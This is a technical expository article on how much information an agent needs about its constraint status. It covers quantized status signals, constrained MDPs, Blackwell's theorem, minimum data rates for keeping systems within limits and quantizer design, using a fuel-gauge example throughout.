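# How Precisely an Agent Must Know Whether It Is Within Its Constraints

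## What it means for an agent to know its constraint status

In control theory, economics and machine learning, an agent is anything that chooses actions in response to what it observes, such as a driver or a trading program. Most agents work under *constraints*, which are limits they must not break. An agent's *constraint status* is its position relative to such a limit, which can mean whether it is within the limit, how far away the limit is, or how much of an allowance remains. The agent acts on a *status signal*, which is the information it receives or computes about its status. Status signals range from an alarm that is on or off to a distance in millimetres.

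An agent can sometimes read its constraint status directly, but in other cases it has to work it out. Wray, Jones and Laird (2023), in *Computational-level Analysis of Constraint Compliance for General Intelligence*, illustrate both cases with driving. For a speed limit, the speedometer gives the driver an immediate reading. American learner drivers must also stay three seconds behind the car in front, which requires them to watch the gap, judge both speeds and keep adjusting. Some newer cars indicate when the driver is following too closely, which makes this rule as easy to monitor as the speed limit. How well an agent can know its status therefore depends as much on its instruments as on the rule.

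### A fuel gauge and its cells

A driver, for example, might always need to keep at least 10 litres in a 60-litre tank because filling stations are far apart. The amount of fuel is the *state*. The *safe set* is the set of states that satisfy the constraint, here 10 to 60 litres. Headwinds and traffic jams make the car burn extra fuel, which the driver did not choose and could not predict. Such a change in the state is a *disturbance*, and the theory usually assumes a known bound on its size.

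The dashboard might show the fuel in litres, as four bars, or only through a warning light. Each of these is a *quantizer*, a rule that replaces an exact value with one of a limited number of levels. Even the litre display is one, since it rounds. A *cell* is the range of true values that a quantizer assigns to the same level. Four equal bars divide the tank into 15-litre cells. A light that comes on below 8 litres creates two cells, 0 to 8 litres and 8 to 60 litres.

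Economists use the same picture to define knowledge. In the lecture notes of Liang (2022), *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, an agent learns only which cell contains the true state, and it knows an event when the whole of that cell lies inside the event. With $\Pi(\omega)$ for the cell around state $\omega$, the states at which the agent knows $A$ are

$$K(A) = \{\omega : \Pi(\omega) \subseteq A\}.$$

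Let $A$ be the safe set, here the fuel levels of at least 10 litres. The driver with four bars knows that the constraint holds only from 15 litres upward, so at 12 litres the driver is within the limit without knowing it. The driver with the warning light never knows that the constraint holds, because the cell for "light off" extends down to 8 litres and so contains unsafe states. If the light came on at 10 litres instead, the driver would always know whether the constraint holds, even though the light has half as many levels as the bars. It would still be a poor warning, because it would come on only after the driver had broken the limit.

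A cell is a *blind spot* if it contains true statuses that call for different actions. The bottom bar is a blind spot because the driver can pass a filling station at 14 litres but should not at 10.5 litres, and a rule based only on the bars must treat the two alike. The same problem arises when researchers compress the states of a decision problem. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if the compressed description leaves out something relevant to the choice, it may be impossible even to express the best *policy*, the rule that turns observations into actions.

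Memory can make up for some of the imprecision of a coarse display. A driver who sees the display drop from three bars to two knows that the tank holds 30 litres at that moment, and can subtract the fuel used from then on. *On Overfitting and Asymptotic Bias in Batch Reinforcement Learning with Partial Observability* (François-Lavet, Rabusseau and colleagues, 2017) describes the general case. An agent has a history $H$ of observations, actions and rewards, and it acts on some summary $\phi(H)$. The summary is *sufficient* if it gives the same probabilities for the hidden state $s$ as the full history does, $P(s \mid H) = P(s \mid \phi(H))$. An agent with a coarse display can therefore know its state quite precisely, provided that it keeps count and has a good model of its own consumption.

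### Five ways to be coarse

A signal can be coarse because it has too few levels or because its levels are in the wrong places. A gauge with fifty marks between 30 and 60 litres and none below 30 does not help near a limit that is well below 30 litres. Both faults are in the quantizer, so checking the gauge again does not fix them, because it gives the same reading.

Timing also limits a fuel gauge, which may update rarely or show an old value. Suppose the car burns between 1 and 2 litres every ten minutes and the gauge shows exactly what the tank held twenty minutes ago. A reading of 40 litres then means the tank now holds between 36 and 38. Because of the delay and the varying burn rate, the driver can infer only a range from the exact reading, and can treat that range like a cell.

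Lastly, the reading may be wrong, as when the car stands on a slope and the float in the tank tilts. If the error can be up to 3 litres either way, one reading is again consistent with a range of true values. Averaging several readings reduces random errors, but it does not make up for missing levels.

The number of levels is therefore a poor measure of what an agent can know. One reading of the four bars carries at most 2 bits and one reading of the light at most 1, but the *data rate*, the number of bits of status information that reach the agent per time step, also depends on how often readings arrive. The data-rate theorem of control theory sets a minimum rate for systems that drift away from their limits if left alone. The usual remedy for late or inaccurate readings is a *safety margin*, room left unused before the limit.

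### Limits on the present and limits on a total

When a limit applies to the state at each moment, as the 10-litre rule does, checking the present state can be enough to establish the agent's status. A limit on a running total, such as an allowance of 200 litres a month, requires somebody to keep a record, because the tank does not show how much of the allowance the driver has used.

The standard model for such problems is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). At each step $h$ of a run of length $H$, the agent observes the state $s_h$, takes an action $a_h$, earns a reward $r$ and incurs a cost $c$. The next state then follows at random, with probabilities that depend only on $s_h$ and $a_h$. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the most popular version as a search for the policy $\pi$ that solves

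$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{H}\gamma_r^{h}\, r(s_h,a_h)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{H}\gamma_c^{h}\, c(s_h,a_h)\Big]\le \xi .$$

Here $\xi$ is the limit, and the discount factors $\gamma_r$ and $\gamma_c$, both below 1, give later rewards and costs less weight. Limits on the present state take the same form if every step outside the safe set has a cost of 1. The model assumes that the agent observes its exact state $s_h$, which is not true when the agent gets only a coarse status signal. The agent does not observe the cost so far unless the designer has included it in the state. Wachi and colleagues also show that a limit on the total can be rewritten as a limit on each step, which requires every cost to fit within the *remaining budget*, the allowed total minus the cost already incurred.

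The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ in the constraint matters a good deal. It makes this an *average constraint*, a limit on the expected total over many runs, and a driver who burns 150 litres in half the months and 250 in the other half satisfies an average limit of 200. An *almost-sure constraint* must hold in every run, with probability one:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{H}\gamma_c^{h}\, c(s_h,a_h)\le \xi\Big]=1 .$$

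The two limits place different demands on the signal. A driver can meet the average limit without ever checking the total, through a fixed habit that happens to use 200 litres on average. To meet the almost-sure limit, the driver must either respond to the total as it grows or choose a habit that uses so little fuel that even the worst month stays under 200. According to Wachi and colleagues, almost-sure formulations usually bring more safety and less reward. For tasks without an end, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, use a third quantity, the long-run cost per step, and warn that a cap on discounted cost does not necessarily cap it.

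A limit on probability is stricter than a constraint on the average but looser than one that must hold almost surely. It requires that the chance of ever leaving the safe set not exceed some small $\delta$. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to enforce this limit with a running total. Over the $T+1$ steps of a run, the method adds $1-\frac{\delta}{T+1}$ for each unsafe state and subtracts $\frac{\delta}{T+1}$ for each safe one. Without discounting, the total equals the number of unsafe steps minus $\delta$. If the expected total is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most $\delta$, and so is the chance of having at least one. The converse does not hold, because a policy that rarely leaves the safe set but stays out for long when it does can meet the limit on probability and fail the one on the total.

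All this assumes that someone can compute the cost. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes explicit constraints, which have a formula that can be checked numerically, from implicit ones, where the system is too complex for a formula and the agent must learn a function to determine whether a state and action comply. With implicit constraints, the agent therefore has only an estimate of its constraint status.

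### Three tests of "safely coarse"

Whether a signal is fine enough depends on what one asks of it, and there are at least three things to ask.

To be sure it can still keep the limit, an agent that reads only the current level needs, for each cell, an action that is safe for every state in the cell and every possible disturbance. It must also have such an action at the next reading and at every reading after that. The four-bar gauge meets this requirement if the driver refuels whenever the display falls to one bar and a station is always within 5 litres' drive, since that happens at 15 litres and the limit is 10.

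How much performance does the coarseness cost? That driver sometimes stops with nearly 15 litres in the tank where a driver with a litre display would have gone on to a cheaper station. Guan, Maity and Tsiotras (2026), in *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning*, bound a loss of this sort. They merge the states of a decision problem into cells and make all states in a cell share one rule for choosing actions. The best value that the merged problem yields then differs from the true best value by at most

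$$\frac{2\epsilon_{\Gamma}+\delta_{\Gamma}}{1-\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the discount factor. The term $\epsilon_{\Gamma}$ is half the largest spread of true values within any one cell, and $\delta_{\Gamma}$ is the loss from the shared rule. The second term is the cost of blind spots. Two states can be equally valuable and still need opposite actions, which is why Guan and colleagues decide where to split cells by comparing the estimated values of actions; estimates of state values alone would miss the problem. In their grid-world example, a coarse cell near one corner forces the agent to pick its direction at random, and it may stall there until a finer partition separates the squares. The division by $1-\beta$ makes the guarantee loose for patient agents: at $\beta = 0.99$ it multiplies the errors by 100. And the bound covers lost reward only, so a signal can do well by it and still let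 the agent break its limit.

The third test is whether anyone can profit from differences that the signal does not show. Suppose a rental firm asks for the car back "full" and checks only that the gauge shows four bars. A customer can return it with 45 litres, which still shows four bars, and save the price of the missing 15. The same gauge may be adequate for avoiding an empty tank. Unlike the first two tests, this one depends on who else cares about the reading and what they know about the cells.

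### Why a finer signal should never hurt, and when it does

It seems natural that more precision can only help, and the statistician David Blackwell made this idea exact. In his terms, an *experiment* is a signal whose probabilities depend on an unknown state. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) calls one experiment more informative than another if, in every decision problem, any risk (expected loss in each state) attainable with the second is also attainable with the first. The second signal is a *garbling* of the first if one can produce it by processing the first further, perhaps with added noise. For finitely many signal values, this means $\nu = \mu Q$ for some matrix $Q$ of probabilities, where $\mu$ and $\nu$ contain the probabilities of the first and second signals, with one row per state. The bars are a garbling of the litre display, with a $Q$ that sends each litre reading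 to its bar.

By Blackwell's theorem, the two comparisons agree. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains the easy direction: whoever has the finer signal can discard detail and act as if they had the coarser one. The driver with litres can convert them to bars and follow the four-bar rule. That driver then breaks the limit exactly as often as the driver with bars, so the argument covers constraints as well as rewards. Blackwell proved the converse, which is harder, in 1951 for two possible states. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof of the general equivalence and removed an earlier restriction to finitely many outcomes.

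The litre display is finer than both the bars and a light set at 8 litres. The theorem does not rank the bars against the light because neither is finer than the other: the light splits the bottom bar, and the bars split the rest of the range. More information also does not always help. In an exercise by Liang, an agent guesses which of two equally likely states is true, using a signal that is right three times in four. A second, independent reading of the same signal does not improve the agent's guesses, which are still right three times in four.

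The theorem applies to a single decision-maker who reasons perfectly. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) write in *Value of information in noncooperative games* that it can fail in two cases: when rationality is bounded and when there are other players.

Bounded rationality includes drawing the wrong conclusion from a reading. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, considers an agent who can hold back, for a payoff of 0, or act, which gains 20 in the good state and loses 30 in the bad one. Acting is better if the probability of the good state is above 3/5, and the agent starts at 1/2. This agent underreacts, so its new belief is always halfway between its starting belief and the correct one. Suppose a signal moves the correct belief to 0 or 3/4. At 3/4 the agent believes 5/8 and acts, so its average payoff is 5, the same as a perfect reasoner's. Suppose instead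 that a more informative signal moves the correct belief to 0, 5/8 or 7/8 with equal chances. At 5/8 the agent believes only 9/16 and wrongly holds back, so its average payoff falls to about 4.58. Overreaction is worse, because it can leave the agent worse off with a signal than without one. Whitmeyer proves that among rules that distort the correct belief in the same way whatever the signal, only Bayes' law (the correct rule) ensures that a more informative signal never leaves the agent worse off and sometimes leaves it better off.

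The imitation argument assumes that the agent already has a good rule for the coarse signal, but a learner must find one, which is harder with little data. With two actions, drive on or refuel, there are $2^4 = 16$ possible rules for four bars and $2^{60}$, about a billion billion, for sixty one-litre levels. François-Lavet and colleagues split the resulting error into bias, which remains even with unlimited data if the summary has dropped something useful, and overfitting, which comes from fitting too many candidate rules to too few observations. A smaller summary may increase bias but reduces the risk of overfitting. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports an experiment in a small grid world of four rooms. With few episodes of practice, a standard learning algorithm found a better policy sooner when given a moderately compressed state. With 1,000 episodes, the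 same algorithm did better on the full state than on any compressed version. The handicap of a finer signal comes partly from ignorance about the problem. A learner that assumes the right rule is "refuel below some level" has only 61 rules to compare on the litre scale.

More information can hurt an agent when other players respond to what it can see. Bertschinger and colleagues use the example of two firms that choose how much to produce. If they choose at the same time, they earn equal profits. If the second firm sees the first one's output before choosing, the first produces more, and the second does best to produce less. With a price equal to one minus total output and no costs, the second firm's profit falls from 1/9 to 1/16. It would earn more if it could not see the first firm's output, but it cannot credibly promise to ignore what it has seen. *Freemium Model for Information Provision*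 (2026) notes that in games even private information can have negative value. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) analyses a game in which a small chance of learning the opponent's move helps a player. Past a threshold, a greater chance hurts, because the opponent switches to a safe move that leaves both with less.

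## The least information that keeps a system inside its limits

The number of levels a status signal needs for every cell to have a safe action depends mainly on how fast the system magnifies small differences. A broom balanced on a palm magnifies them quickly, so a small misjudgement of its lean soon becomes a large one. A fuel tank does not magnify them, since two tanks that differ by a litre still differ by a litre after the same trip. When the state is a single number, simple arithmetic gives the exact minimum number of levels.

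### A state that doubles at every step

Let the state $x$ be a number, such as the lean of the broom, that changes from one step to the next by

$$x' = ax + u + w .$$

Here $x'$ is the next state, the *gain* $a>0$ is the factor by which the system multiplies differences between states, $u$ is the agent's action, and $w$ is a disturbance that can take any value in a range of width $d$. The agent must keep the state in an interval of length $L$. With $a=2$, the lean doubles at every step unless the agent corrects it.

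Suppose the agent knows only that the state lies in a cell of width $c$. One step stretches the cell to $ac$. The action moves the stretched cell but cannot narrow it, because the agent applies the same action wherever in the cell the state lies. The disturbance then adds $d$. The next state can therefore be anywhere in a range of width $ac+d$, and the agent is sure to respect the limit only if that range fits into $L$. If $N$ equal cells divide the interval, then $c=L/N$ and

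$$\frac{aL}{N}+d\le L,\qquad\text{so}\qquad N\ge\frac{aL}{L-d}.$$

Any whole number that meets this condition is also enough, because the agent can choose for each cell the action that centers the range in the interval. Using cells of unequal width does not lower the number here, since the widest of $N$ cells is always at least $L/N$ wide.

With $a=2$, $d=1$ and $L=10$, the formula gives 20/9, or about 2.2, so the agent needs three levels. Each of the three cells is 3.33 wide and grows to 7.67, which fits within the limit of 10, whereas two cells of width 5 would each grow to 11. At $L=1.25$ the agent needs ten cells of width 0.125, each of which grows to exactly 1.25.

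| Room $L$ | Slack $L-d$ | Fewest levels | Width of each cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 3 | 33.3 |
| 10 | 9 | 3 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 1.25 | 0.25 | 10 | 0.125 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 22 | 0.05 |
| 1.01 | 0.01 | 202 | 0.005 |

The required precision grows without bound as the slack shrinks. More slack reduces the number of levels needed, but never below three, because the ratio stays above 2 however large $L$ is.

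Rungger and Zamani (2017), in *Invariance Feedback Entropy of Uncertain Control Systems*, give an example with no slack, in which $a=1$, the limits are −1 and 1, and the disturbance also ranges from −1 to 1. An agent with an exact reading can stay within the limits by choosing $u=-x$, which leaves only the disturbance. No other action is safe at $x$, so any two states need different actions, and every cell with more than one state is a blind spot where no single action is safe for all the states. No finite number of levels is therefore enough. If each limit moves outward by 0.01, 101 levels are enough.

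Solving the condition for $L$ gives $L\ge d/(1-a/N)$, where the right-hand side is the length of the shortest interval in which $N$ levels can hold the state. Sahai and Mitter, in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, work through a case with $a=3/2$ and disturbances between −1/2 and 1/2. The agent learns only whether the state is positive and pushes it by 3/2 in the opposite direction. If the state starts between −2 and 2, it stays there. This interval has length 4, the minimum the formula gives for two levels. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that a simple comparison of volumes rules out a shorter interval, however the agent uses its one bit.

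An agent that takes readings more often can use coarser ones. Suppose the broom's lean still doubles over a full step, but the agent reads and acts every half step. The gain per half step is $\sqrt2$, and a disturbance range of about 0.41 per half step gives the same total of 1 over a full step. With $L=10$, two cells of width 5 each grow to only about 7.5 before the next reading, so a two-level signal is enough, whereas acting once per full step required three levels.

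### Why an alarm for violations comes too late

An alarm that sounds only when the state has left the safe set is always silent while the agent is within the limit. During that time the signal has only one possible value, so it carries $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. The agent can infer from the silence that it has not yet broken the limit, but not how close it is to the edge of the safe set. Until the first violation, it therefore acts exactly as it would without the alarm, and any sequence of disturbances that would push it over the limit without the alarm would also do so with it.

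An agent that knows its starting state exactly but gets no further readings can be sure of staying within its limits only for a while. In the doubling example, the range of possible states has width 1 after one step, then 3, 7 and 15. With $L=10$, the agent can be sure of staying within the limit for three steps, but at the fourth some sequence of disturbances breaks the limit whatever it does.

The condition for doing without any information follows from setting $N=1$. It becomes $aL+d\le L$, which requires $a<1$ and

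$$L\ge\frac{d}{1-a}.$$

The agent can do without information only if the dynamics bring the state back by themselves and the limits leave room for what the disturbances do in the meantime. With $a=1/2$, disturbances between −3 and 3 and limits at −6 and 6, the agent can do nothing and never break the limits. Rungger and Zamani use the same system with limits at −4 and 4. The ratio $aL/(L-d)$ is then $4/2=2$, and the agent needs one bit at every step, even though the system on its own shrinks the difference between any two states. They stress the contrast with earlier theorems, which depend only on the gain and would give a necessary rate of zero.

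The fuel tank is the borderline case, $a=1$. Differences in fuel level do not grow on their own, but the uncertainty about fuel burned adds up, so the driver eventually needs some information, though very little. Suppose the safe range is 50 litres wide, consumption is uncertain by 1 litre per step, and the driver can add fuel on the move to replace the expected consumption. A driver who knows the level to within a 25-litre range can go 25 steps without a reading. The possible levels then span all 50 litres, and one yes-or-no reading of whether the level is above the middle halves that range to 25 litres.

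A violation alarm is useful when a limit allows brief excursions, as an average constraint may, because the agent can react after the crossing. If the designer moves the alarm's threshold inside the safe set, the alarm becomes an ordinary two-level signal. Sahai and Mitter's example shows that two levels can be enough when $a<2$, but deciding where to put the threshold is a separate problem.

An agent can need a signal at every step even if the signal hardly ever changes, and averaging the information over time hides this need. Rungger and Zamani describe a system that alternates between two safe states and can at any step fall into a third safe state, where it stays. Each state requires its own action. Only the time of the fall can vary, so a long run has few possible histories and the average information per step approaches zero. The agent still needs one bit at every step, because it has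 to act correctly right after the fall, whenever that comes.

### The data-rate theorem

As the room $L$ grows, the ratio $aL/(L-d)$ falls towards $a$. The best-known result in this field concerns that limit, where the state must remain bounded but the bound is not fixed in advance. If the state is a single number and $a>1$, the data rate must then exceed $\log_2 a$ bits per step.

When the state consists of several numbers, the system stretches differences by different factors in different directions. These factors are the absolute values of its *eigenvalues* $\lambda_i$, and control theorists call an eigenvalue unstable if its factor is at least 1. The *data-rate theorem* gives the condition

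$$R>\sum_{|\lambda_i|\ge1}\log_2|\lambda_i| .$$

A system that multiplies errors by 3 in one direction, by 1.5 in another and by 0.5 in a third needs more than $\log_2 3+\log_2 1.5\approx2.17$ bits per step. The third direction adds nothing because errors there shrink on their own. The reasoning is the same as for cells on a line. Each step multiplies the volume of possible states in the two unstable directions by $3\times1.5=4.5$. A message with $N$ possible values can reduce that volume by at most a factor of $N$, so the uncertainty grows unless $N$ averages more than 4.5.

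Kawan and Delvenne (2014), in *Network entropy and data rates required for networked control*, trace the subject back to Delchamps. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits more general versions of the theorem to Tatikonda and Mitter and to Hespanha and colleagues, and the versions for noisy systems to Nair and Evans and to Sahai and Mitter. It also cautions that steering the state to a point, keeping it in a set and bringing it back from anywhere all require the same rate in linear systems, but are fundamentally different problems in nonlinear systems, which stretch differences by amounts that depend on the state.

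The condition does not depend on the size of the disturbances, but their size still determines how far the state strays. It also matters whether the disturbances are bounded. Normally distributed noise is unbounded, so a disturbance larger than the whole interval will eventually occur, and no amount of information lets an agent respect a fixed limit with certainty. The agent can still keep the average size of the state finite. Nair and Evans (2005) treat this case in *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates*. According to Kostina and colleagues, they proved that a quantizer with fixed levels always fails, however many levels it has, because a large enough disturbance throws the state so far beyond the outermost level that the agent cannot recover it. They also proved that an average of $\log_2 a$ bits per step is enough when the number of levels may vary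 over time.

Kostina and colleagues showed that if the number of levels must stay the same at every step, the agent needs $\lfloor a\rfloor+1$ of them, the gain rounded down plus one. For $a=2$ that is three, as in the table, and for any gain below 2 a single bit is enough. Most of the time their agent receives the sign of the state and pushes the other way. On a fixed schedule it instead receives a bit that shows whether the state is still inside the range the agent assumes. If it is not, the agent stops pushing and tests larger ranges, multiplying the size by a fixed factor each time, until it finds the state. The agent has to remember the schedule to know which kind of bit it is receiving.

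### Counting plans

To keep a system inside a given set $Q$, one can count plans. Without disturbances, an agent could in principle look once at its starting state and choose a whole sequence of actions. Let $r(\tau)$ be the smallest number of such plans, each $\tau$ steps long, that covers every start, so that from each state in $Q$ at least one plan keeps the system in $Q$. The *invariance entropy* is the rate at which this number grows:

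$$h_{\mathrm{inv}}(Q)=\lim_{\tau\to\infty}\frac1\tau\log_2 r(\tau).$$

When $x'=2x+u$, the distance between two states that follow the same plan doubles at each step. Both must still be in the interval of length $L$ after $\tau$ steps, so they can start at most $L/2^\tau$ apart. Covering the interval therefore takes at least $2^\tau$ plans, and the entropy is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit per step.

Colonius and Kawan introduced this quantity in 2009. In 2004, Nair and colleagues had defined *topological feedback entropy*, which uses cells instead of plans. Kawan and Delvenne report that the two are equal when both are stated for discrete-time systems. Either one is the smallest data rate at which an agent can keep the state in $Q$, and for linear systems it is again the sum over the unstable eigenvalues.

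Kawan and Delvenne extend the idea to several agents that share one constraint, such as drones that must keep their distances from each other within a given range. For controllable linear systems, each agent has its own minimum information rate, and a surplus at one cannot make up for a shortage at another. But when the task is to keep chaotic systems moving in step, one system can do without any information if another receives twice as much.

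### Counting cells when there are disturbances

A list of plans doesn't work when there are disturbances, because the current state no longer determines the state two steps later. Rungger and Zamani illustrate this with a toy system that has two safe states. Each state has only one safe action, different from the other's, and that action may lead to either state. The agent therefore needs one new bit of information at every step, however well it knows the past, and the older entropies don't capture this requirement.

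Their replacement, *invariance feedback entropy*, starts from a finite set of cells that cover $Q$, with one action for each cell that keeps the state in $Q$ whatever the disturbance does. At each step, the agent has to find out which of the cells it may have reached it is actually in. One multiplies together the number of possible cells at each step along the worst sequence of $\tau$ steps, takes the logarithm, divides by $\tau$ and lets $\tau$ grow. The entropy is the smallest value that any choice of cells can give. Rungger and Zamani prove that no coder, which turns the state into messages, and controller can together keep the state in $Q$ at a data rate below this entropy, and that some pairs come arbitrarily close to it. Tomar joined them for the 2021 journal version.

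For a linear system in $n$ dimensions with matrix $A$ and disturbance set $W$, they derive the lower bound

$$h_{\mathrm{inv}}\ge\log_2\left(|\det A|\;\frac{\mu(Q)}{\big(\mu(Q)^{1/n}-\mu(W)^{1/n}\big)^{n}}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is length, area or volume and $\det A$ is the product of the eigenvalues. In one dimension the expression in the large brackets is $aL/(L-d)$, the ratio from the scalar derivation. If the disturbances vanish and all eigenvalues are unstable, what remains is the data-rate theorem.

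The information needed for a given amount of slack grows with each dimension. An agent that must keep two such doubling numbers within $L=1.25$ needs at least $2\times3.32$ bits per step. But the bound can be much too low for a system that stretches some directions and shrinks others, because the determinant includes the shrinking ones. With factors of 2 and 0.1 and tiny disturbances, the bound is negative, although the doubling direction alone needs at least one bit per step.

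### What memory saves

The scalar derivation assumed an agent without memory, which at each step uses the current level and nothing else. Rungger and Zamani prove that in one dimension such an agent needs exactly $\lceil aL/(L-d)\rceil$ levels, the ratio rounded up. The rounding is the only possible loss compared with the best agent that has memory, and it is at most

$$\log_2\!\big(1+2^{-h_{\mathrm{inv}}}\big)\le 1\ \text{bit per step.}$$

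In the example with $a=2$, $d=1$ and $L=10$, the lower bound is $\log_2(20/9)$, or 1.15 bits, and three levels require $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. The difference is 0.43 bits, which is within the permitted loss of 0.54 if the entropy equals its lower bound.

Memory recovers most of that difference. Suppose the agent knows that the state lies in a range of width 9. Three cells of width 3 cover this range, and the cell containing the state grows to width 7 by the next step. Two cells of width 3.5 cover the new range, and each grows to 8. Two cells of width 4 cover that range, and each grows to 9, which restarts the cycle. The agent distinguishes $3\times2\times2=12$ possibilities in three steps, or 1.19 bits per step, which is 0.04 above the bound. However, the coder and the agent must both keep track of the current range, and the levels must move with it.

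At $L=1.25$ the ratio is exactly 10, so ten fixed levels match the best possible rate and memory saves nothing. Because the bound on the loss falls as the entropy rises, memory saves little whenever limits are tight. In more than one dimension, the same bound holds only if some memoryless scheme reaches the rounded-up number, and Rungger and Zamani left open whether one does.

### Channels that lose or corrupt messages

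So far, we have assumed that every message arrives intact. The usual measure for channels that make errors is *Shannon capacity*, the highest rate at which a channel can carry bits with as few errors as desired, if the receiver accepts a long enough delay. An agent near a limit cannot accept a long delay, because its own errors grow while it waits.

Sahai and Mitter give the example of a channel that transmits an exact real number half the time and loses it otherwise. Its Shannon capacity is infinite, since one real number can hold any number of bits. They use it to control the system with $a=3/2$. Each successful message lets the agent cancel the state completely, leaving only the new disturbance. The chance of $i$ losses in a row is $(1/2)^i$, and during them the state grows by a factor of $(3/2)^i$. The average size of the state stays bounded because the growth per step times the chance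 of a loss is $3/2\times1/2=0.75$, which is less than 1. The average of the square grows without limit because the corresponding product is $9/4\times1/2=1.125$, which exceeds 1.

Observing a system is easier than controlling it. Sahai and Mitter consider an observer who estimates the state of an already stabilized system through the same unreliable channel. The observer's mean squared error stays bounded because a wrong estimate doesn't affect the next state. A controlling agent's errors do affect the next state, and the gain multiplies them.

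The measure they propose instead is *anytime capacity*. New bits enter the channel at every step, and the receiver keeps revising its estimates of all earlier bits. A system has anytime reliability $\alpha$ if the probability that any bit at least $k$ steps old is still wrong is at most $K2^{-\alpha k}$ for some constant $K$. The anytime capacity $C_{\mathrm{any}}(\alpha)$ is the highest rate at which this is possible. For $a>1$, to keep $\mathbb{E}|x|^{\eta}$ bounded, a channel must satisfy

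$$C_{\mathrm{any}}(\eta\log_2 a)\ge\log_2 a ,$$

where the sender also sees what the receiver got. The argument of $C_{\mathrm{any}}$ comes from the growth of errors. A mistake $k$ steps old has grown by $a^k$, so its contribution to the average has grown by $a^{\eta k}$, and its probability must fall at least that fast. Sahai and Mitter also prove a converse, by which a channel with enough anytime capacity and slightly more reliability than this is good enough.

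The channel that loses half its messages is consistent with this condition. A run of $k$ losses has probability $2^{-k}$, so the channel's reliability is at most 1. With $a=3/2$, keeping the average bounded requires a reliability of 0.58, which is below that limit, but keeping the average square bounded requires 1.17, which is above it.

Keeping the state within a limit in every run requires still more of the channel. If the channel can turn any symbol into any other, however rarely, a long series of errors is always possible, so no fixed interval is certain to contain the state. Sahai and Mitter show that the probability of large deviations can at best fall as a power of their size. To guarantee a fixed interval, the channel needs a *zero-error capacity* of at least $\log_2 a$. This capacity is the highest rate at which the channel can carry bits with no errors, again assuming the sender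 sees what arrives. A channel that flips one bit in a hundred has a Shannon capacity of 0.92 bits, above the 0.58 that $a=3/2$ requires, but its zero-error capacity is 0, so an agent using it can meet some average constraints but no almost-sure ones.

### What the theorems take for granted

The derivations put no limit on how far the agent can move the state in one step. In the example with $L=10$ and three levels, it must be able to move the state by 6.67, two thirds of the interval. The derivations also assume that the disturbance can take any value in its range. Sahai and Mitter mention an exception with $a=4$ and a disturbance that is always either −1 or 1. One bit per step identifies the disturbance, so an agent that knows its starting state can work out every later state with fewer than the usual $\log_2 4=2$ bits per step.

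A more serious assumption is that the agent knows the gain. Okano and Ishii (2014), in *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties*, study systems without disturbances in which the gain lies somewhere between $a-\epsilon$ and $a+\epsilon$. For a single number, their condition on the number of levels is

$$N>\frac{2\log(1-\epsilon)}{\log\frac{a-\epsilon}{a+\epsilon}},\qquad \epsilon<1 .$$

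If the gain is between 2.5 and 3.5, the right-hand side is 4.1 and the agent needs five levels. Four would be enough for any known gain in that range. The agent needs the fifth because an uncertain gain makes the next state uncertain in proportion to the size of the present one, so the cells far from the target have to be narrower. If $\epsilon$ reaches 1, even exact readings do not help, since a state of size $M$ leads to a range of possible next states at least $2M$ wide. The result covers agents that allow for the full range of gains at every step. An agent that learned the gain from experience might need less information.

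A small modeling error can matter even more for nonlinear systems. Da Silva and Kawan (2016), in *Robustness of critical bit rates for practical stabilization of networked control systems*, warn that the quantities that determine the minimum bit rate can jump when the system changes slightly. They prove that the minimum rate changes smoothly under certain conditions, chiefly that every direction clearly expands or contracts.

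These results all assume unlimited computation and memory. Sahai and Mitter's coder and controller can store their entire history and apply any function to it. If the channel has finitely many symbols, and the controller stores only the last few messages and does not randomize, it has only finitely many actions to choose from. Even keeping an average bounded then requires zero-error capacity.

Finally, the basic theorems assume a coder that measures the whole state exactly and chooses what to send, so the rate limit applies only to what it sends. Sahai and Mitter show that bounded measurement errors don't change the required rate, although the state then varies over a wider range. But many status signals have no such coder. A fuel gauge with four bars, for example, cannot switch to finer bars over the range where the driver knows the level to be, so even a driver with a perfect memory cannot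 use the cycle of three, two and two cells. The minimum rates still apply to such a gauge, but it may need to deliver much more information than the minimum.

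## Where the levels of a coarse signal should lie

Most instruments, like the fuel gauge, have fixed levels, so someone must decide in advance where to put them. Control theorists have studied this problem mainly for an agent steering a drifting system towards a target, but much of what they found also applies to an agent approaching a limit.

### Equal cells and restless motion

The obvious choice is a *uniform quantizer*, whose cells all have the same width. An example is the earlier doubling system, $x'=2x+u$, with no disturbances, a target at 0 and cells one unit wide with whole-number boundaries. A simple agent acts as if the state were at the midpoint of its cell. When the state is 0.3, the agent assumes 0.5 and chooses $u=-1$, which takes the state to −0.4. The state then moves to 0.2, −0.6, −0.2 and 0.6 before returning to 0.2. It repeats these last four values forever, in a *limit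 cycle*, instead of coming to rest.

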